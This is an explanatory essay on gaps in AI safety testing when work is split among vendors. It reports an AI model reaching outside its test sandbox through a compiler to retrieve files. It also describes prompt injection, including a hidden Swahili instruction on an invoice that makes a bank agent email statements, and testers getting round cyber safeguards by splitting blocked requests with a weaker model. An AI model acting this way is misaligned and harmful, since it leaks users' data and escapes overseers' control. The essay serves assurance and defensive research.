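# Gaps in AI safety testing when the work is split among specialist vendors

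## AI assurance, test scope and untested combinations

AI assurance is testing, auditing or certification that aims to give other people justified confidence in an AI system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks, and communicating the results to whoever must decide whether to rely on it. The company that builds or deploys a system can do this work itself or hire an outside firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives outside firms a particular role because they can check claims independently and bring skills the client may lack.

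It is hard to find one firm with all of those skills. Someone who can judge whether a chatbot's answer in Lao is dangerous may not know how to break into a web server. So companies often hire several specialists and give each one part of the job. Even when every specialist does excellent work, this division may leave dangerous conditions untested, depending on how the parts fit together.

### Agents and the ways into them

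The question is most pressing for agents, which are AI models that can act through tools as well as answer in text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term has no settled definition, and provisionally defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A tool is software the model can call, such as a web search, a mail program or a database query. The model writes a request, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished.

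Each tool also gives an attacker another point to attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Testers also use the term for a single such point, which is more convenient here. The chat window is one attack surface, and a document that the agent opens is another.

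The document matters because of prompt injection, an instruction planted in material an AI system reads, which the system follows as if its user had given it. In a taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An application joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved file into one text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions from the data. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

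NIST and the Frontier Model Forum also use the term "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the attacker and types the instruction. The narrower sense, which they call indirect, is the relevant one here because the attacker and the user are different people and the user is often the victim. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions. The agent that manages the inbox reads the email, collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker.

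### What a test covers

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Penetration testing is a related but older and more formal method, in which testers carry out an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems within an agreed scope. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* describes it as "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security". A proper penetration test may therefore cover only part of a system, and a clean result is then evidence only about that part.

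OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, treats conventional penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies. A penetration tester looks for flaws in logins, servers and the interfaces between programs, while an AI security tester tries to get the model to do something it should not. The guidance recommends combining the two for agents, on the grounds that an integrated view is more effective than either alone. But the two trades developed separately, and a client can easily buy each service on its own.

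The scope of a test is a written statement of the systems, surfaces, methods and dates it covers and those it excludes. Penetration testers set it in advance, in a document that NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry describes as both a set of constraints and a grant of authority. Testers stay within the scope, even when something outside it looks interesting, because they have no authority to test beyond it. The UK government's *penetration testing* page tells public bodies to settle, among other things, whether a supplier has permitted anyone to examine its system.

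A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, describes such cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. The tests can be large. In a summary of its work on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. The system card gives fuller descriptions.

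A model card describes the developer's tests of the model, but not the agent a buyer builds by connecting that model to its own tools and customer records. The buyer still depends on the developer's tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

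### A bank with four testers

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent chats with customers, opens documents they upload, looks up their accounts, prepares payments and sends email. The bank hires four firms to test the agent, each well regarded in its field.

| Firm's specialism | What the firm varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Non-English safety | The language of harmful requests: Swahili, Igbo, Lao | Every request arrives in the chat window |
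| Prompt injection | Where the planted instruction sits: an invoice, an email, a web page | Every instruction is in English |
| Web application security | Attacks on the login, the upload form and the interfaces behind them | The model's behaviour is out of scope |
| Fraud misuse | The scheme: forged letters, fake refunds, false identities | A customer types in English |

The agent passes all four. A small business then uploads a supplier's invoice and asks the agent to prepare the payment. At the foot of the invoice, in pale type, is an instruction in Swahili to email the business's last three bank statements to an outside address. When the agent opens the file, the model receives that instruction in the same text as the business's request. The model either treats the instruction as part of the invoice or follows it and calls the email tool.

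The first firm tested the bank's AI system in Swahili and the second tested it on invoices, but nobody tested it on invoices written in Swahili, so nobody knows how it would handle them. All four firms' reports are accurate, yet the bank's managers could read every one without learning that this combination was untested.

Every attack has both a language and an entry point. A document is an entry point and so can be described as an attack surface, but Swahili can't, because language is a property of the attack itself. NIST's taxonomy classifies the two separately. It lists translation into a less common language as a technique for getting past a model's safety training, and the power to alter documents or web pages as a capability that the attacker holds.

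A test factor is anything a tester can vary, such as the attack surface, the language or the number of turns in a conversation. Vendors specialise in different factors. One sells language coverage, another sells injection testing, and the bank's fraud firm organises its work around the attacker's goal. A crossed test varies two or more factors together to try their combinations. None of the four tests the bank bought crossed language with entry point.

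### Three gaps that splitting can cause

The Swahili invoice is an untried combination, and it is only one of the ways in which a divided job can go wrong.

Another gap is a surface that nobody was hired to test. The bank's agent might also search an index of documents that customers have sent in over the years. OWASP advises testers to query such an index directly, using the credentials of different customers, because a search component that returns another customer's records has failed even if the model declines to repeat them. OWASP adds that red teaming by prompts alone will miss many faults of this sort. At the bank, the injection firm plants text and watches the model, and the web firm's contract lists the login, the upload form and the interfaces behind them, so neither firm's scope includes the index. One ordinary test of the index would expose the fault, with no unusual combination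 needed.

The last gap arises when every firm has tested its part but nobody combines the findings. A pass usually comes with minor observations. The web firm notes that the email tool accepts any recipient, and rates this low because a website visitor can't call the tool. The injection firm notes that a planted sentence occasionally changes the wording of a reply, and rates this low because only the wording changed. The fraud firm mentions in passing that the agent can open full statements, as the bank intended. Together, the firms' separate PDFs contain evidence of all three ingredients of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", according to the Frontier Model Forum: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is far more exposed to theft of private data than an agent with two.

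Distinguishing these gaps is useful because they have different remedies. A missing surface needs a wider contract, an untried combination needs a crossed test, and unjoined findings need a competent person who reads all the reports and has the authority to act on them. That person might be a lead assessor, who coordinates specialist testers and is responsible for the overall conclusion. Missing surfaces and untried combinations are both coverage gaps, meaning conditions that an attacker or user can bring about and that no tester has tried. OWASP advises recording such gaps because "coverage gaps are findings", but that works best for gaps a tester can see. The language firm has no particular reason to report that it did not test Swahili in invoices, since invoices were outside its scope.

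A reader of the four reports might make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. This is a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial unit of analysis, such as one component tested in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They accept that individual audits may focus on particular domains, provided that the assessment ecosystem as a whole covers everything.

Many testing faults have nothing to do with dividing the work among vendors. A test can be shallow. Models don't respond identically every time, so OWASP tells testers to repeat their attacks and report rates instead of a single pass or fail, and NIST warns that evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. A test can also be out of date. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding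 software and users' habits change. And a test can run on the wrong version, such as the bare model without the live system's filters, permissions and tools. A single firm doing all the testing could make all three mistakes, so an incident that follows one of them is poor evidence against dividing the work.

A single tester can also leave combinations untried, because there are quickly too many for any budget to cover. A critic of split assurance therefore needs to show that dividing the job makes gaps more likely or harder to notice than they would be with one tester who has the same money. That tester might well know less about Swahili or web servers. According to the UK government's roadmap, UK providers already report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, and Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise.

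### The case against split assurance

Set out in steps, the case has four premises:

1. Companies divide the testing of their AI systems among specialists.
2. Combinations therefore go untested.
3. Combinations can behave differently from their parts.
4. Nobody else catches the difference.

If all four premises hold, split assurance lets through dangers without any sign of them in the separate reports. The conclusion fails, or is at least much weaker, if any premise is false. None of them is obviously true, so it is fairest to check each one against the evidence separately.

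The claim that companies divide safety testing among specialist vendors needs evidence of who tests what. A long list of such vendors would not be enough, because a specialist's clients may also employ a generalist.

The "therefore" in the second premise is weak because divided work can overlap. OWASP's procedure for prompt injection includes a step where testers vary each attack, for example with synonyms, encodings or changes of format, and translation would fit into that step. A firm testing for prompt injection that added twenty languages to its routine would have closed the bank's gap without consulting anyone.

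The third premise concerns what statisticians call an interaction, the amount by which the combined effect of two factors differs from the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example for the bank, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal) is 2% for English instructions in the chat window. Switching to Swahili raises the rate to 5%, and moving the English instructions into a document raises it to 12%. If the effects simply add, Swahili instructions in a document should succeed 15% of the time. A measured rate of 40% would mean an interaction of 25 percentage points, which the bank could not have predicted from either specialist's results. If the measured rate were 15%, the bank could have predicted it from the separate tests without testing the combination.

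The rate could also come out below 15%. According to NIST, translation works because the translated text falls outside the model's safety training but within its abilities. Swahili is often a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training. If a model reads Swahili badly, a request in that language may get past its safety training, but the model may still fail to carry it out. Experiments are needed to determine which outcome occurs in which models.

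The fourth premise is the easiest to forget. The model's developer may have already tested the combination, the bank's own security staff may try it, or monitoring may flag the strange email as it leaves. Controls outside the model also matter. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on an agent with narrow permissions can cause a serious leak when the agent has broad ones. If the bank allows email only to approved addresses, the Swahili instruction fails even if the model follows it. But that restriction would not stop a different instruction on the same invoice that changed the account number for the payment, because that attack needs no email.

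## Market studies and published test reports: how testing is divided today

The bank and its four testers are imaginary. Real companies' contracts are private, so it is hard to find out how they divide the work, but two kinds of public document help. Market studies count the firms that sell AI assurance and describe their products. System cards sometimes name the outside firms that tested a model and describe what each one did.

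### What assurance firms sell

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms sell AI assurance in the UK. Of these, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, 84 are specialists and 33 are what DSIT calls in-house adopters. Specialists make up 16% of the total, but their number has grown quickly from the 17 found in a 2023 government study.

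At the bank, a specialist was a firm that tested one kind of risk. DSIT uses the word for any company whose core business is assurance, so its 84 specialists would include a firm that does bias audits, red teaming and staff training for the same client. DSIT would class a large consultancy that sells a single narrow AI test as a diversified firm. The figure of 84 therefore doesn't measure how many firms test only one kind of risk.

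Much of what these firms sell isn't testing. DSIT sorts their products into two groups. One is advice, training and help with setting up procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing AI systems. It also cites research by a forum of UK regulators, which found that larger providers tend to audit a system over its whole life cycle, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance. Most of the 84 specialists are small, so many of them may spend their time on a client's policies and paperwork and never attack its AI system in any language.

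Clients may not be asking for red teaming either. The study's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries found that 94% were familiar with performance testing, but only 35% were familiar with red teaming. If most business leaders are unfamiliar with red teaming, few companies can be buying several kinds of it from several firms. A more likely problem for a typical buyer is that no outsider has attacked its system at all.

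The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists 161 assurance firms based in the UK and describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. Their services are often bespoke and may combine several assurance processes in different ways, which the government sees as an obstacle to certifying those processes. This variety is also evidence against a strict division of one firm per risk, since a bespoke contract could either include or omit a case like the Swahili invoice.

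*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a briefing paper supported by Imperial College London, drew on 15 interviews with government officials and suppliers. One organisation in the UK intelligence community runs its reviews and audits in-house and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. The police, by contrast, outsourced the testing of live facial recognition for accuracy and bias to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

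Neither arrangement is much like the bank's, because the intelligence organisation has its own team at the centre and the police had one main contractor. But Karner and colleagues describe conditions in which a bank-like arrangement could arise. Government buyers told them that they struggle to judge which companies are good and to identify which types of assurance to buy. A buyer who is unsure what to order is unlikely to notice something that neither of two orders covers. Karner and colleagues also warn that a national testing laboratory might check individual models and miss integration risks, which are faults that appear when a model is connected to other systems, but they give no case in which this happened.

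All of this makes the bank's situation plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Supplier counts don't show how many firms one client hired, what scope each firm had, or whether anyone compared the scopes. The evidence that would settle the matter is in procurement files, but procurement is one of the points of control least visible to outsiders. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade body techUK, points out that it is also one of the most important, because most organisations buy AI instead of building it.

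### The outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1

System cards are more informative about actual engagements, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is unusually detailed. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Some testers instead received an early "helpful-only" copy without safeguards, because they would learn little about what a model can do if it refused to answer.

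| Outside party | Domain | Version | Time or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Automating AI research | Mythos 5.1 | Access for 10 business days | Probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| Trajectory Labs | Cyber misuse | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Cyber misuse | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise |
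| Gray Swan | Cyber misuse | Fable 5.1 | 24 code scenarios, 200 chat queries | No working attack code; useful answers to 2 queries |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 | 1,804 attacks, 37 scenarios | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts |
| Frontier Design Group | Biology | Mostly an early helpful-only copy | Five biologists, 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
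| Dyno Therapeutics | Design of RNA sequences | Final Mythos 5.1 | Eight attempts, each with a two-hour tool budget | Comparable to the best human candidates |

The outside work is divided by risk, and none of these engagements was about language. To that extent, the first premise holds even for a developer with a very large testing budget. But the division is less strict than the bank's. Gray Swan, a security company, worked on both cyber misuse and prompt injection. Anthropic also bought overlapping tests where it was most worried, with three separate firms attacking the cyber safeguards.

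Trajectory Labs, one of those three firms, also tried to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits, which are working attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards blocked any request that stated this goal, so in ten sessions the testers split the job into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, worked examples and explanations, without telling the model the target. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the dangerous steps.

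A tester who tried only one request or one model would have missed this route. Anthropic doubts that the route helps attackers much, since it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. Still, the episode weakens the second premise, because a specialist with a narrow assignment and some imagination can vary things not listed in it.

The length of a tester's access can be a misleading guide to how much independent testing took place. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, had access to the model for ten business days, but its own tests covered three tasks. It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also said that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. This was a sensible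 use of ten days, but it left the external assessment heavily dependent on Anthropic's own testing.

Anyone combining these results would also have to account for the different versions tested. The biologists mostly used a copy without safeguards, METR assessed Mythos 5.1, and the cyber testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Each choice suits its purpose, but findings about what the unguarded model can do describe a different system from findings about what the guarded model refuses.

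### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the date of Anthropic's card. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a report by Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking tasks. It covers three sets of tests, all about offensive cyber capability.

The largest improvement came on FrontierCyber, where the model gets real software or hardware and a security objective, with no planted flaw to find. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the "elite" group. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. Irregular does not state the testing period.

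Irregular is careful about what individual successes mean. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code on web pages, and used it to run its own code. The test configuration had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines such code, and Irregular explains that a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. Explaining this is good practice, because a reader who saw only the number of solved challenges might think that Astra had taken over an ordinary browser.

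These results concern Astra as an attacker. Irregular's evaluation doesn't address attacks on Astra, for example through a document it opens, but OpenAI did test for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI also found the improvement against jailbreaks in longer sequences of steps, which suggests that at least some of its tests varied the length of the interaction. It tested the model in realistic browsing and workplace environments as well. But the overview contains no attack success rates and names no outside testers, and OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for more.

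Even when two developers publish scores under the same benchmark name, the scores can be hard to compare. Anthropic notes in a footnote to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, that each lab's CyScenarioBench scores are based on different tasks. A bank choosing between two labs' models couldn't treat the gap between their scores as a difference in ability.

### Attack success rates in coding, computer use and browsing

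Anthropic reports its prompt injection results separately for coding, browser use, and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical desktop.

| Surface | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
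| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the last column include probes, which inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browser use, Anthropic also switched on a classifier, a separate model that screens the tool calls the main model makes and blocks dangerous ones.

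The surfaces were tested with different attacks, so the results don't show that coding is over a hundred times more dangerous than computer use. Both coding rows used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The browser attacks came from earlier testing against an older model, and the attacker had only ten attempts in each scenario.

The order is reversed on Gray Swan's separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks, where the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use and 0.3% for coding. A vendor that tested only coding agents could therefore rate Fable 5.1 as either weaker or stronger, depending on which attacks it used.

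Earlier results also showed large differences between surfaces. In February 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, highlighted results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. In a graphical environment, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A report on the coding agent alone would have been accurate but useless to someone deploying the model on a desktop.

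### When one safeguard weakens another

The coding results for Fable 5.1 include a case of two protections working badly together. The first is a safeguard against cyber misuse. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. This is meant to keep criminals from using the newer model's hacking skills.

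The classifier fired very often during the injection tests. With the earlier attacker, the older model answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and no attack on them succeeded. At the older model's rate, about 36 of those attacks would have succeeded.

The stronger attacker produced the same pattern on a larger scale. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, and every success came through the older model. In the browser tests, an older model took over in 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time after a handover and under 1% of the time otherwise.

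The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The classifier selects which requests to hand over, so the requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 may have contained different, weaker attacks. Gray Swan also trained the earlier Shade attacker against older Claude models, which probably favours attacks that work on such models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the handover made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of cases with the older model and 0.07% with Fable 5.1, so the effect depends on the attack. But Anthropic attributes most of the coding gap between Fable 5.1 and its more robust related models to the handover, and says it is working on the interaction between its classifiers.

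If two vendors divided this job, the cyber vendor would check whether the classifier catches hacking requests and find that it does, since Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the ceiling on Anthropic's own test of this. The injection vendor would test Fable 5.1 without the classifier and find almost nothing wrong. Both reports would be favourable, but a customer who connected the complete product to a code repository would face an attack success rate of 9%, or 57% against the better attacker, before the injection probes reduced it.

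This example requires no rare language, only a test of the product with all its parts switched on. Anthropic included the handover in these figures for the first time in this card. The arrangement is still in use. Anthropic released a successor model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and explains on that model's product page that most of its own applications still send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows from the contents of the new model's system card that it again includes a METR report on capabilities and a section on prompt injection.

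### Which combinations the card covers

The table below is a more systematic check of three pairs of test factors in the card's chapters on cyber misuse, harmful requests and agents. A pair is "crossed" if Anthropic reports a result for a test with both conditions present at once, "separate" if it reports a result for each condition but none for the two together, and "neither" if it reports no result for either.

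| Pair of factors | Code | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Language with tool use | Separate | Harmful requests in seven languages, as single messages; malicious tasks for agents with tools, with no breakdown by language |
| Multi-turn conversation with prompt injection | Separate | Long conversations with a simulated harmful user; planted instructions in agents' tasks, with no comparison by number of user turns |
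| Image with tool use | Crossed | Browser agents that meet planted instructions in screenshots or page text, with one rate for both |

The first row shows the bank's gap. Anthropic tested harmful requests across 16 areas of its usage policy in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them when it ran without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and to 99.53% on the consumer site, which has one. Both figures pool all seven languages, so they could hide a serious weakness in one. The tests didn't include Swahili, Igbo or Lao. The model refused 85.71% of the 112 tasks in the tests of malicious computer use, and the tests of malicious coding used 61 prompts. None of those results is broken down by language.

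Keeping the tests separate might matter, because performance on single messages can be a poor guide to performance in longer conversations. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single messages that posed a potential risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. On child safety, the figures were 99.90% and 84%. Length alone doesn't explain these gaps, because the longer tests also use different scenarios and grading. Still, a buyer who saw only the single-message results would misjudge how the model behaves over a conversation. With the consumer site's system prompt, the longer-conversation results rose to 94% for suicide and self-harm and 100% for child safety, so testers also need to vary the system prompt.

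A stricter rule would change the third row. Some attacks reached the browser agent through screenshots and others through page text, but Anthropic doesn't publish separate rates. The combined 2.64% therefore doesn't show whether an instruction is more dangerous in an image than in text. The second row also depends on how a turn is defined. An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and counting each step as a turn would make nearly every injection test a multi-turn test. The missing case is one in which a user talks to the agent for an hour and the planted instruction arrives late in the conversation.

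This table covers one card from one developer, so its three rows can't show how the industry behaves. OpenAI's overview is too brief to analyze the same way. The result is still informative because Anthropic had the translated requests, agents and people it needed to test language and tools together. It tested many other combinations, including language with policy area, injection surface with safeguards, and conversation length with system prompts. A lack of communication between vendors therefore can't explain the gap in the first row.

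### The in-house objection

That leads to the main objection to drawing conclusions about vendors from a system card. Anthropic says that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. The outside firms add to a programme that the company designs, and the company sees every result. If an internal team tests the combinations, or puts the findings together, then it does little harm that Trajectory Labs never looked at prompt injection. There is already a party with a view of the whole, though an interested one. (Proposals for an independent lead assessor would give that role to someone else.)

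The card contains good evidence for this objection. Anthropic's own staff used an outside firm's attack tool and reported that the cyber classifier interacted badly with injection resistance. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. There, a finding in one domain changed the assessment in another, which didn't happen with the bank's four PDFs.

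Some of the in-house testing is also much less compartmentalised than any vendor's. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions, as many as it ran for Sonnet 5.5. The probing model can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, or connect the target to real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scores every session on several dozen dimensions, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. Most such scores are uninteresting, but the method can catch a problem where no specialist would have looked.

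There are two reasons not to accept the objection completely. The first is that in-house teams miss things, even when one team is in charge of everything. During external testing, a partner gave Fable 5.1 an isolated environment (a sandbox) and access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that made the compiler retrieve files from outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic and the partner both regard the incident as minor, but Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this case and the more serious cybersecurity incidents before it.

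The other reason is that the objection, though it holds for Anthropic, may not hold for the bank. A frontier developer can afford a large staff of testers. The defence officials whom Karner and colleagues interviewed described third-party services as "critical" because they themselves lack the skills and resources to do all of the assurance. A company in that position has no internal team to fall back on, and the developer's team has never seen the company's agent. So split assurance is probably a greater danger among the laboratories' customers than at the laboratories, although nearly all the published evidence is about the laboratories.

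### Tests that the public doesn't see

A test missing from a report may still have taken place. Developers leave results out for many reasons, including commercial secrecy, the risk of instructing attackers, and lack of space. The card contains some direct evidence of this. Before publication, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but noted that it omitted two further observations of concerning behaviour. Anthropic replied that these came from external partners, that it would need a third party's approval to describe them, and that it considered both less worrying than the compiler incident. METR also mentions using a source of information that it could not disclose.

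The codes in the table therefore describe what has been published. "Separate" means that a reader can't find a combined result, though someone at Anthropic may have one. This limits the case against split assurance, but the bank still has to decide from what it can read.

There is some published evidence on language and tools. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its behavioural audit. Most of the sessions are in English, so the scores give too little weight to misbehaviour that occurs more readily in other languages. Coverage is also thin for very long tasks and for agents working with other agents. Some sessions may be in other languages, perhaps with tools, but a minority of 4,100 sessions, spread over about 2,100 scenarios, would give only a rough idea of what an agent does with a Swahili instruction at the foot of an invoice.

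## Theoretical arguments that separately tested parts can fail together

Anthropic's card gives one result for harmful requests in seven languages and another for agents with malicious tasks. A reader who wants to know how agents handle malicious tasks in those languages has to infer it from the two results. The bank's managers have to make the same kind of inference from their four reports. Logic and statistics can show whether such an inference is sound, but finding out how often real systems fail this way takes experiments.

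### Safe components, unsafe assembly

Engineers objected to judging safety one component at a time long before AI agents existed. *System safety engineering* (2014), a review of the accident researcher Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her central claim: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". She reasons that serious failures rarely come from one broken part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can happen when no part is broken, because working components interact in unsafe ways.

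The Swahili invoice would cause an accident of this kind. The document reader passes on every word of the file and the email tool delivers the message it receives, so both work as designed, but the bank statements still go to a stranger.

According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a safety claim covers every foreseen state of a system and its environment. A test score is an average over the cases tried, so good scores on four separate tests don't establish that a system is safe in every foreseen state, especially those that none of the tests included.

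Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can misjudge an AI company by generalizing from one part of it. The auditor may examine the safest system and miss a riskier one, or rely on a test of settings that the company has since changed. The company may protect its public interface well but leave the model's weights exposed. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help cause harm when other software connects it to a long series of tool calls.

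An unsafe combination of components is more likely to go unnoticed when testing is split among vendors, because each vendor reports on its own component and nobody reports on the whole system. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor. Anthropic's handover of flagged requests to an older model was a real case of an unsafe combination, because a working misuse classifier sent requests to a model that was easier to trick.

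Two recent papers give mathematical versions of the argument. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately minimal proof that treats a system as a set of capabilities with rules for combining them. Suppose that anyone with capabilities A and B can also do C, and that C is forbidden. An agent with only A is safe, and so is an agent with only B, but together they can do C. At the bank, A might be reading customers' statements, B sending email to any address, and C leaking the statements. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent a rule that requires both A and B, so a reviewer who relied on one would miss the danger.

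*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result that amounts to an argument against lists of approved parts. Ideally, two agents would both be on a certifier's list exactly when they are safe together. Suppose agent A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1. All four must then be on the list. But if A1 is unsafe with B1, the list contains an unsafe pair. A more cautious certifier could leave A1 off, but that would also rule out its safe pairing with B2. The paper also considers a monitor that reads every agent's context, and notes that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

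These proofs show that testing parts separately doesn't guarantee that the assembled product is safe. They don't estimate how many real combinations are dangerous, and a particular product may still be safe.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested the idea on real models, using 300 tasks that each called for useful code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong model, refused the tasks. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually tried them but lacked the skill. So the researchers, playing the attacker, asked Opus for ordinary, secure code and then asked Llama to add the flaw.

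Together, Opus and Llama succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while Opus alone succeeded on none. Llama alone succeeded on 2% with a single request and 3% when it did both steps itself, so splitting the tasks into steps doesn't by itself explain the gain. But some pairs gained little. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded on 25% alone, 24% with the small model Claude 3 Haiku and 31% with Opus.

The tasks were synthetic and another AI model, GPT-4, graded the code, so the exact percentages may be off, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for that to matter much. In 2026, Trajectory Labs similarly got a weaker model to supply the dangerous steps that Fable 5.1 wouldn't. In both cases the parts came from different suppliers, and even a very thorough test of one supplier's model alone would have missed the combined result.

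### How to measure an interaction

The bank's problem concerns combinations of test conditions, and the interaction between those conditions measures what separate tests miss. The invented rates below show how often a planted instruction succeeds. "Tool delivery" means that the agent encounters the instruction in something a tool returns, such as an opened file.

| | Chat window | Tool delivery |
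|---|---|---|
| English | p00 = 2% | p01 = 8% |
| Swahili | p10 = 5% | p11 = 30% |

The first digit after each p records the language and the second records the delivery, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the change. The interaction is then

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

If the separate effects simply added, the combination would succeed 2 + 3 + 6 = 11% of the time. It succeeds 30% of the time, so the interaction is 30 − 5 − 8 + 2 = 19 percentage points.

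Now suppose that the combination succeeds only 6% of the time. The separate results still predict 11%, so the interaction is −5 points. The two changes partly protect the bank when they occur together, and someone who added up the vendors' findings would overestimate the risk.

The first three rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which case the bank is in. The fourth, p11, is the success rate of a different attack, one that uses Swahili and a document together. No law of probability ties it to the other three rates, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the interaction could be anywhere from −11 to +89 points. p11 would be at most 5% if it measured the chance that the Swahili attack and the document attack both succeed, because two events can't both happen more often than the rarer one.

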